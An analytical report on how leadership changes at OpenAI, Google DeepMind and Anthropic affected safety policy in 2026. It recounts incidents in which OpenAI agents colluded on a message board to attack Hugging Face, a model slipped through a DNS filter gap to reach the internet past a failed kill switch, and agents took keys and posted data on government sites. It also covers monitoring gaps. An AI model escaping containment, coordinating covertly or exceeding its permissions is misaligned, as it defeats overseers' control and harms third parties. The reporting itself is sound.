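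Chen argued that safety staff inside the research organisation would have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Critics quoted in TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* replied that a safety team has less power to delay a product when it reports to the people building it. Both could be right, because a tester who joins a project early can influence its design but may find it harder to object at the end to a model their own manager has spent a year on.

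Chen's memo also said, according to Wired, "We are training models at a much faster cadence," and that release cycles had "come down greatly". On this account, the safety teams needed reorganising partly because the company was moving faster, which would have been true under any head of safety.

In August, the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left after less than a year. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) noted that Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of safety teams, had left in July. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had split up the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and that senior staff in existing teams were taking over cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told TNW (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026), explaining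 that the leaders for these areas all reported to Jain. The two accounts largely agree on who does the work but differ on whether those people still form a team.

### The Hugging Face break-in and the first pause

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, and another research group investigated at OpenAI's invitation. In its August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another had communicated on a message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

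OpenAI had chosen to concentrate its monitoring on models its own staff were using and on its largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest, so it did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. Heidecke's departure, which the press had reported by 11 July, before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, is very unlikely to have caused this gap.

The company immediately halted research runs in which models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a more restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the rest case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that pause on 18 August, after the two weeks had ended but while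 the largest planned run was still on hold.

The same statement described a new monitoring system. Automatic detectors check a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to stop the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. A model could therefore have had about an hour before anyone had to step in. OpenAI wrote that monitoring required extra computing power and that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". This is one of the clearer increases in safety spending at any lab.

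A second worry was Astra, an unreleased OpenAI model that had played no part in the break-in. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the *Preparedness Framework*. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

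OpenAI had changed what "critical" required in April 2025. The first version of the framework had ruled out further work on a model that still scored critical after safeguards. The 2025 version allows development and release to continue if OpenAI's leaders judge that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated a model critical for the first time. It had launched that model, Astra, by 11 September. The delay lasted about five weeks at most, and the outcome depended on how much confidence OpenAI's leaders had in the new safeguards.

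### Paul Christiano joins the board

Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of a model's answers guide its training. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and worked on testing advanced models at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI appointed him to its board on 9 September 2026.

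Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that Christiano was joining the boards of both the company and the nonprofit. According to the OpenAI Foundation's more precise announcement, he has a vote on the Foundation's board and a place on the Safety and Security Committee, but is a non-voting observer at the company. Because the Foundation controls the company, his vote could matter a great deal in a crisis like the one in 2023, but it gives him much less say in the company's week-to-week decisions.

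He said he joined because AI had advanced very rapidly in the past year while "alignment remains a difficult technical problem", which made the committee's job "more important and more challenging than ever". He also warned, according to Jordan News, that AI could soon cause a catastrophic and irreversible loss of human control, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on a path to reduce this risk to an acceptable level.

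Some critics saw the appointment as part of a campaign for political influence. According to Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026), AI companies had hired a series of senior officials, which had led to accusations that they wanted to shape regulation. The Foundation addressed the most direct conflict of interest by announcing that Christiano, in his government role, will stay out of all matters concerning OpenAI and all evaluations of models. It said it wanted him because its governance is stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". Both motives may have contributed, since an appointment that reassures regulators is also more useful if the new director is known to be independent.

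The Foundation also tied the appointment to commitments it had made to the two attorneys general in October 2025, so some of the reasons for strengthening the board predate the summer's accidents. But the accidents may well have influenced the choice of someone so worried about loss of control.

### The second pause and the November rules

On 20 September, eleven days after Christiano's appointment, an OpenAI model escaped its restrictions again. It was being trained on search tasks with an offline copy of the web and was not supposed to reach the live web. The model found a gap in the filter on the system that translates website names into addresses, and used the gap to contact a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped that training run and, about five days later, also halted all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

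OpenAI said its safety case, a structured argument that an activity is safe enough, had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet" (quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). The safety case had also assumed that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's "kill switch" also failed.

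On Friday 25 September, hours before the wider halt, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites during the summer. At the Department of Education, they found developer keys for accessing data. At the Securities and Exchange Commission, they found public information and posted it elsewhere without being told to. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that neither case appeared to involve the disclosure of non-public information.

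Those summer incidents came to light in September because OpenAI was reviewing its agents' past activity. Counting incidents by the date of the news report therefore shows a cluster just after Christiano joined, even though some of them happened earlier. OpenAI was also looking much harder for incidents after July than before.

On 28 September, while the pause was in force, OpenAI published guidelines for future training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company argued that a lab should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that AI models are hard to analyse as rigorously as aircraft or nuclear plants. The pause ended on 1 October.

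The more permanent rules came on 18 November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*. It requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. Training takes place without a live internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, and staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

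Several of these rules closely match a particular failure. A model had found a way onto the internet, so OpenAI cut the connection. The stop mechanism had reportedly failed, so OpenAI promised one that works in seconds. This match is better evidence than timing alone that accidents influenced the rules, since a board that only wanted more caution would have had no special reason to choose these measures.

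California sued OpenAI on 16 November, two days before the rules came out. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) reported the state's claim that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI can't have built its new controls in two days, and it had been describing earlier versions since August. But it may have expected a lawsuit for months, and the prospect of defending its safeguards in court would have given it a good reason to write them down.

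### Three dismissals and a resignation

Around the time the second pause ended, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the break-in investigation, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact. Jasmine Wang was a program manager. On 8 October the three published a letter warning that dismissals "executed and communicated so abruptly" were making colleagues afraid to speak (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

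They gave separate accounts of why they had lost their jobs. Korbak said a manager told him it was because of how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said he had heard that he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting and the IT department never removed it, although she had asked.

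OpenAI denied punishing anyone for raising concerns. It said "a thorough investigation" had found breaches of its policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It told NPR that each of the three had broken the rules more than once, and that the breaches went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It also shared an internal memo in which a research leader "strongly" agreed with the recommendations in their letter, including continued work with outside evaluators.

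OpenAI has not published the evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI employees who work with METR now know that a colleague in the same role lost his job and says nobody told him which conversation was the problem. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, a careful employee might respond by telling METR less.

METR's access also matters to the board, because its investigators read internal records that directors would otherwise hear about from managers. This gives the Safety and Security Committee a second source of information. Altman had promised on 12 September to give outside evaluators more access. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, which METR grew out of, so he is well placed to notice if that promise lapses. Whether METR keeps its access will be better evidence about the dismissals than either side's statements.

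David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

### What the order of events suggests

| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
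| By 11 July | Press reports Heidecke's departure | Gizmodo |
| July | Agents break into Hugging Face; OpenAI halts some research runs | OpenAI |
| 7 August | OpenAI slows work on Astra | Axios |
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in some training | OpenAI |
| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra "critical" | OpenAI |
| 9 September | Christiano joins the board | Axios |
| 20 September | A model reaches the internet; OpenAI stops that training run | IANS |
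| About 25 September | The second pause begins, covering all of OpenAI's most capable models | Condon |
| 1 October | The second pause ends; press reports the three dismissals | Forlini |
| 16 November | California sues | Los Angeles Times |
| 18 November | OpenAI publishes its new rules | OpenAI |

Both of OpenAI's training pauses followed an incident, and OpenAI gave the incident as a reason each time. In the summer it paused some training, with no new safety expert on the board. Its long August statement about that pause does not mention the board or the safety committee. OpenAI later stopped training its best models, just over two weeks after Christiano, a worried safety expert, joined the committee. People would probably have credited Christiano with this second pause if the first had not happened.

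Christiano, who was new to the committee, may still have influenced how far the second pause went. The September incident was much less serious than the break-in, since the model only reached a chatbot, yet OpenAI's response was broader. In the summer it paused one kind of training on models intended for release and restricted other work case by case. In September it stopped all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The company may also have been more alarmed by a second escape in three months, because it believed it had fixed the problem. OpenAI said it paused because an assumption in its safety case had turned out to be false, which would justify a broad halt whoever sat on the board.

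Outside pressure had also grown between the two pauses. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July calling for a slower pace, and in September a researcher at Anthropic resigned with a warning that drew lawmakers' attention. On 11 September Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that Altman had told staff he might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs. Much of this pressure was a reaction to the break-in, so the two are hard to separate as causes. The White House pushed against slowing down. President Trump said in late September that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".

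The slowing of Astra is the best evidence for written rules. Although no accident involving Astra had occurred, OpenAI applied the restrictions that its framework required because its tests could not rule out a level of ability that it had defined in advance. The break-in a few weeks earlier probably made staff less willing to assume that an ambiguous result was safe, but without the threshold they would have had to argue over whether the result required any action.

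After its safety managers left, OpenAI added monitoring, paused training twice and tightened its rules, although the departures alone would have suggested weaker safeguards by the autumn. The managers may have left partly because the safeguards were weak, and the break-in may then have confirmed this. The break-in seems to have changed OpenAI's behaviour more than the departures did, at least within a few months. Losing experienced people could still cause harm later, when their successors face a problem that no recent accident has made obvious.

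OpenAI's safety decisions varied widely under Altman, which is evidence against the view that the chief executive determines them. In 2024 the company limited its tests of GPT-4o to about a week to meet a launch date. In 2026 it stopped training and testing its best models for about six days without waiting for an agreement with its rivals. Competition evidently left him room to do that, though perhaps not for much longer. The biggest change by then was in the models, which could now attack other companies. A different chief executive might have monitored every run from the start, or might have kept training through September.

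## Google DeepMind in 2026: Demis Hassabis hands over daily control

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, gave up the title of chief executive on 5 August 2026. He became chair of the unit and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and still runs Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery business. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over daily operations as senior vice president. He reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

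Nobody took over the title of chief executive, so there is one fewer layer between the lab and the rest of Google. A Google spokesperson said Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on the lab's major decisions (Cai, 2026, *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*). Those decisions may include releases, but under Google's published rules a committee approves releases, and it is unclear whether he can overrule it.

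### Kavukcuoglu already ran Gemini

The handover was more gradual than the announcement suggests. In June 2025, Pichai made Kavukcuoglu Google's chief AI architect and a senior vice president reporting directly to him, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025). Five people told Cai that by August 2026 Kavukcuoglu had overseen model development for more than a year. Two said Hassabis had handed management of Gemini to his deputies soon after starting the project in 2023. The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) quoted Sergey Brin, a Google co-founder who came out of retirement to work on AI, as saying in June 2026: "Koray actually organizes the groups and has them deliver stuff."

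Comparing the months before and after August 2026 therefore means comparing two periods when the same man ran Google's main models. If his leadership really began in June 2025, his record includes both Gemini 3, which briefly overtook its rivals that November, and the delayed models of 2026, a problem Google hoped the reshuffle would fix. At a meeting on 6 August, he and Hassabis told staff that daily work at the lab would stay the same, which was probably close to true for the people building Gemini.

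The people around Kavukcuoglu changed more than his own job did. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and Oriol Vinyals had been Gemini's technical leads. Both left to start a company, Discovery Loop, on the day Google put Kavukcuoglu in charge of Gemini 4 (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind shakeup*). Some of the departing leaders' staff had been unusually free to do research unrelated to training Gemini, and Google did not immediately tell them what would happen to their projects.

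### Why Hassabis stepped back

Pichai and Hassabis (2026) gave the official reasons for the handover in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Hassabis believed that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, was "close at hand", and he wanted time for the big picture. Pichai put more emphasis on speed, writing, "We have to accelerate all this work". In a separate memo, Kavukcuoglu wrote that the lab's mission to build AI responsibly had not changed, and that the lab had to operate with "absolute intention and velocity".

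Press reports put more weight on the lab's bad year. In May, Google presented Gemini 3.5 Pro, its next flagship model, and promised it for June. It missed that date and another in mid-July, and the model was still in testing on 10 August, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). In one week in June, Noam Shazeer, another leader of Gemini, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize with Hassabis, left for Anthropic. Employees attributed the departures to aggressive recruiting by rivals, frustration at falling behind, and hopes of getting rich from shares in companies about to go public.

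Brin had been pressing the lab to move faster since at least April, when he told hundreds of employees at a meeting that it had to. Anthropic previewed its powerful Claude Mythos model the same month. Google's senior executives were also increasingly unhappy with how little attention Hassabis paid to commercial needs, according to a Financial Times report relayed by 鲍 in *诺贝尔奖得主让位，联合创始人布林复出*. One grievance was his decision to give away AlphaFold, the lab's system for predicting protein shapes, which earned almost nothing. A person close to Google disputed that there were tensions.

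Hassabis may simply have wanted to go. Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, cites a report that he had been withdrawing from daily management for a year and had never much enjoyed being a technology executive. The explanations are compatible, since a company that wants faster products has little reason to keep a chief who would rather do science. None of them involves a safety failure. The bad results before the change were late models and lost staff, so the pace of releases was the outcome most likely to recover on its own afterwards.

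### Release decisions

Google released three smaller models under the name Gemini Flash and no new flagship in the four months before the handover, and at least four models in the four months after it. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, described Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, as Google's fourth model in seven weeks. The first of the four must have appeared around the end of September, about eight weeks after Hassabis stepped back.

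An increase from three releases to four is almost no evidence of a faster pace. If seven launches fell at random across two equal periods, the later period would get at least four of them half the time. The counts are also rough, because there is no agreed rule for when a new version counts as a new model.

The models improved much more than the count suggests. In early August, Google's strongest released model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs on Artificial Analysis's index of overall performance. Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on 28 October, 12 weeks after the handover. The time Google spent on safety tests matters more for safety than the launch date, but outsiders do not know how much of those 12 weeks went to testing.

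Google first opened Carbon only to selected users. A limited release lets a lab find problems while few people can cause them or be harmed by them, but it also saves computing power, and Google was short of its own AI chips (TPUs). Google also had an existing practice of gradual release. In its progress report from early in the year, Google (2026) described expanding models and products region by region to leave time for safety work in different languages. The restriction on Carbon is therefore weak evidence that the lab had become more cautious under Kavukcuoglu.

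The delay to Gemini 3.5 Pro is equally weak evidence that Google DeepMind had been cautious under Hassabis. Cai's sources say Google held the model back because internal tests showed it trailing rivals in areas such as coding, which is a commercial reason rather than a safety one.

Safety reports are a fairer test of the new leadership than the number or dates of launches. AI developers usually publish a model card with a new model, describing its abilities, limits and safety test results. In March 2025 Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public, calling the release experimental, and published the model card about three weeks later. Hassabis was then in charge, and Kavukcuoglu had not yet had his first promotion, so a late card for one of the Gemini 4 models would continue a practice that predates the handover. It is unclear whether Google has done better with these models, but the dates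 and contents of their cards can be compared with those of the 2025 card.

### The Pentagon contract

A release decision also covers who may use a model. Google made its most disputed decision of this kind before the handover, in April 2026, when it agreed to let the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, later signed a letter urging Pichai to reconsider because they feared the military would use Gemini for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Alex Turner, who had worked on the lab's AI safety team for more than two years, resigned over the contract in June after arguing against it inside the company for months.

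In February 2025, Google deleted from its AI Principles a promise not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. Nolan traces a union drive among DeepMind's London staff to that deletion. The staff asked Google to recognise their union in May 2026. Google declined to do so voluntarily but offered talks through a conciliation service.

Hassabis and Dean had both signed a public pledge in 2018 that humans should never leave the decision to take a life to a machine. In *The messy politics behind Google's big AI shakeup*, Field (2026) reported that Tyler Johnston, who founded a group that monitors the AI industry, suggested the contract may have contributed to both men's moves. Johnston inferred this from their known opinions. Dean explained his own move by saying that a start-up could make decisions that were not purely in a company's financial interest,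 which fits Johnston's theory but doesn't confirm it. If Johnston is right, a decision about who could use Gemini contributed to the change of leader.

The contract is also evidence that the head of Google DeepMind had limited power over such decisions. Google signed it while Hassabis, who had publicly opposed autonomous weapons, was running the lab, and employees addressed their protest to Pichai. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed similar contracts, but competition evidently did not force companies to sign, since Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions and accepted the loss of its military business. Hassabis would have needed Google's agreement to do the same.

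### The responsibility team leaves DeepMind

In late August, Google announced that it was moving its responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. This change could affect Google's safety work more directly than the others. The Wall Street Journal obtained the internal email, and Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026) summarised the Journal's report. The team tests whether Google's models could help someone cause harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, and studies the psychological effects of chatbots on their users.

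Staff objected that they would lose independence and see less of the Gemini developers' work. Google turned down some who asked to join research groups that were staying in DeepMind. It replied that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across all its models and products.

Google had made nearly the opposite argument in April 2024, when it announced in *Building for our AI future* that it was moving responsibility teams from its research division into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Testers who sit with the developers hear about a worrying ability in time to change the training, while a central team can apply the same standard to Search and the Gemini app. In 2026, the staff were afraid of losing the closeness to developers that Google had given as its reason for the 2024 move.

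In July, OpenAI had moved its safety staff the other way, deeper into the research organisation. Critics objected that they would be too close to the people whose work they judged, while Google's staff feared being too far away. A team can do good work under either arrangement if it gets early access to models and someone senior acts on its findings. The risk at Google is that access now depends on cooperation between two divisions with different bosses. If the testers first see a model when it is nearly finished, they will have to test it in the last weeks before launch, when a bad result is most disruptive.

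It is hard to tell whether Google was already planning before August to move its AI safety team into global affairs. *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reports that the move was part of a wider reorganisation in early September. But on 6 August, one day after the handover, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told staff that several nontechnical teams would move from DeepMind into the corporate structure. Kavukcuoglu could hardly have devised that plan in his first day, and the Financial Times reported that the reshuffle had been in preparation for months.

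Nobody has reported whether the responsibility team was among those the two men had in mind. "Nontechnical" is an odd description of people who test models for weapons risks, though some of their colleagues may do policy work. If the team was included from the start, Google probably decided on the transfer and the handover together, and neither caused the other. If it was added later, Kavukcuoglu is more likely to have influenced the transfer, although people above him would have had to agree to a move into another division.

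The 90 people kept working for Google after the transfer, which was not reported as a cut in safety spending. Computing power may matter more than the transfer. One source told Cai that senior managers in Google's cloud division expected Kavukcuoglu's appointment to ease their dispute with DeepMind over scarce TPUs. Brin was pushing for more resources for recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human help. Google planned to spend as much as $205 billion on capital investment in 2026, so its safety researchers could get more chips even if their share shrank.

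### Incidents

There is no public evidence that Google's incident rate rose or fell after August. The best-known incident under Hassabis dates from 2024, when Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures of people and the company suspended the feature. Constantin relays an account of Hassabis's later departure in which he responded to the incident by demanding and getting more control. By that account, the incident changed the leader's powers, the reverse of the effect a before-and-after comparison is meant to detect.

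A lack of reported incidents is weak evidence of safety, since OpenAI found some of its own incidents only by searching old records. If the responsibility team becomes worse at spotting threats after its transfer, as some people inside Google feared, Google could record fewer problems while its models become more dangerous.

### Did the new leader speed up the releases?

There is a reasonable case that the reorganisation removed obstacles and brought the models out sooner. Four people told Cai that Google had fallen behind because of structural problems. Some said coding had received too little computing power because of a shortage and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders, and all four blamed bureaucracy for slow releases. The Straits Times reported that splitting the work between London and California had complicated decisions and frustrated researchers in both places. One person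 in California with the final say could settle such disputes quickly, and all of his former co-leads on Gemini had left.

Gemini 4's release in the autumn looks like the end of a project that was already under way before the reshuffle. Google said it had begun training the model by then, and *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Hassabis's farewell memo praised the "great progress" on new models and mentioned Gemini 4 by name. Its engineers had therefore done much of the work before August. Kavukcuoglu may well deserve credit for Gemini 4, but for his work as Hassabis's deputy.

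In October, Google reported that its internal measure of AI capability had been rising at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend, which Google credited to more computing power and organisational investment. "Organisational investment" could include the reorganisation, or it could mean hiring and better tools. One would not expect a steady rise over the whole period if a new leader had transformed the lab in August.

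Pressure from rivals probably explains more than either man does. Anthropic's lead prompted Brin's speech in April, and the same pressure appears in Pichai's explanation of the handover in August. A company determined to catch up would probably promote the manager it associated with delivery and also release its models as soon as they were competitive. The two would then occur together even if the promotion had no effect. OpenAI was also speeding up, and it had not changed its chief executive.

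Hassabis would probably have released Gemini 4 in the autumn too, perhaps a few weeks later. He had agreed to the earlier deadlines, or at least had not prevented them, and Google missed them because the model was weak. It is less clear that he would have let Google move the responsibility team out of DeepMind. He had fought for DeepMind's independence for years and had the standing to make the transfer awkward for Pichai. But he was still in charge when Google planned at least some of the moves out of DeepMind, and he helped announce them.

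In four months, Google has released stronger models and moved its testers. That is too little time to tell whether serious incidents have become more common, because they are rare and may come to light long after a launch. The first model that Google plans, trains and tests entirely under the new arrangement will be more informative than any Gemini 4 model. By then the responsibility team will have worked outside DeepMind for a full development cycle and will know whether the Gemini developers still show it models while there is time to change them.

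## Anthropic and xAI: how much safety policy changed while the chief stayed

Anthropic and xAI have never changed their chief executives, so their records give a rough idea of how much a lab's safety policy changes without a new leader. Dario Amodei has led Anthropic since he and six colleagues founded it in 2021. Elon Musk has led xAI since he started it in 2023, and he stayed in charge when SpaceX, which he also runs, bought it in February 2026.

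Anthropic's main set of rules on catastrophic risk is its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Anthropic's changelog lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. From October 2024 on, the longest gap between versions was a little over nine months, so a new chief arriving at any point in that period would have seen a revision within ten months, whatever their views on safety. Some revisions were small, but the one of 24 February 2026 removed the policy's best-known promise.

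### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The version that Anthropic adopted in May 2025 set thresholds in advance. One was the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a biological weapon. Before releasing a model that could do this, Anthropic had to make it hard to misuse and hard to steal, to a standard it called ASL-3. If even temporary measures fell short, Anthropic would withdraw the model, or delete its weights (the numbers that training produces) if the problem was theft. It would also pause training any equally capable model until its security was good enough.

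A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if a rival reached a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate them.

In February 2026 Anthropic reversed its default, and it now promises to delay a model only in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, meaning models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. In the first, Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor soon will. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk or until it loses its lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model has contained the risk and Anthropic has not yet matched them. It promises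 no delay in the more likely case, where several labs are close together and some are careless. Stricter measures for future models, such as security that could stop a foreign government from stealing one, became recommendations for the whole industry.

Writing for GovAI, a research organisation, Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic did not weaken the protections it already had. At first they disliked the loss of the pause commitment. They came round to the new version partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause, and thought it better for the company to drop a promise openly than to leave in place a promise it would not follow.

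In exchange, Anthropic mostly offers disclosure. It will publish a risk report on its models every three to six months and a list of nonbinding safety goals. One new rule reduces the chief executive's power. Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the risk report and the release plans that depend on it. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on the danger that rivals' models pose anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

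Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was competition. It argued that if careful labs stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic also said in its announcement that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that laboratory studies of biological risk took so long that stronger models were available before the studies ended. It added that the US government was putting economic growth ahead of safety, and that one company might be unable to build some later safeguards alone. RAND, a research institute, describes the strictest of its own security standards as "currently not possible".

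The argument from competition is hard to dismiss, but it has no obvious stopping point, since there will nearly always be a rival that might go ahead. It also explains the timing poorly. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he had been pushing for it for about a year and that the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery. He put more weight on flaws in the old design, in which the next set of safeguards was so demanding that the company had an incentive not to conclude that a model needed them.

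Commercial pressure may also have contributed. A week before the change, *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Amodei had admitted the company struggled to balance safety with profits.

Critics felt misled. One of them, replying to Karnofsky's post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, recalled more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. A sharper objection in the same thread was that Anthropic would only ever have paused if its leaders thought pausing was a good idea, because otherwise they would change the policy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risk of extinction from AI, wrote that he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected large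 revisions, and that his earlier writing on such commitments had discussed escape clauses. The footnote supports his account of the text, but Anthropic can't reasonably blame outsiders for missing it after letting its staff describe the policy as firm for two years.

### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

About six weeks later, the same chief executive made an unusually cautious release decision. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to offer it to the public, citing a leap in its ability to hack. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It could not tell how much better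 the model was at finding flaws in practice. The restriction was therefore more than publicity, though Anthropic may have overstated part of the danger.

Anthropic restricted the release within weeks of publishing the February version of its policy, which did not require it to do so. The May 2025 version had listed hacking as an ability Anthropic was watching, and had said the company would consider "tiered access controls or phased deployments" for models that were good at it. The February version dropped that passage and, as Williams and Freund note, no longer mentions hacking.

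The public waited about two months for a model of this class. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. As with Gemini 4 Carbon, saving computing power may have been a second motive.

Under Amodei, Anthropic both abandoned the pause and withheld Mythos. If a new chief had taken over in January 2026, that person would have been blamed for abandoning the pause, and a chief appointed in March would have been credited with withholding Mythos.

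### The trust, the founders and the board

New directors could in principle explain either decision. Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, the trust uses a special class of stock to elect and remove a majority of the directors. The stock has no economic value and gives the trust no say in most other matters.

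The trust acquired this power gradually. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) set out the original plan, under which the trust would choose one of five directors at first and three of the five later, as time passed or the company raised more money. By October 2026 it controlled four of seven seats, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Anthropic has not said which body appointed one of the four, Chris Liddell, a former Microsoft finance chief and White House official. By process of elimination, loops concludes that the trust did.

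| Date | Change on the board | Directors in office whom the trust chose |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Jay Kreps joins | 1 of 4 |
| May 2025 | Reed Hastings joins | 2 of 5 |
| February 2026 | Chris Liddell joins | 3 of 6 |
| April 2026 | Vas Narasimhan joins | 4 of 7 |
| May 2026 | Kreps resigns | 3 of 6 |

Directors chosen by the trust were a majority of the sitting directors for only a few weeks in the spring of 2026. In early October, the trust had still not filled Kreps's seat. Amodei breaks ties as chief executive, so a vacancy in one of the trust's seats helps him.

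Liddell is the only director whose arrival date might suggest a link with the February rewrite, and he had been on the board for less than two weeks by then. Karnofsky had started pushing for the rewrite about a year earlier, before either Liddell or Hastings was a director. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge on California's supreme court, became a trustee on 21 January (Anthropic, 2026), also long after the work had begun. He and Liddell could have objected to the final text, and their views may have mattered at that stage, but outsiders do not know how anyone voted. Narasimhan joined after Anthropic had announced the Mythos restriction, so his appointment cannot explain it.

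Cuéllar later left the trust to take a job at Anthropic, according to the company. The move is awkward because the trust is meant to check the company from outside, and a trustee who hopes for a job there has a reason to be agreeable. There is no sign that this influenced Cuéllar, and he was only one of five trustees.

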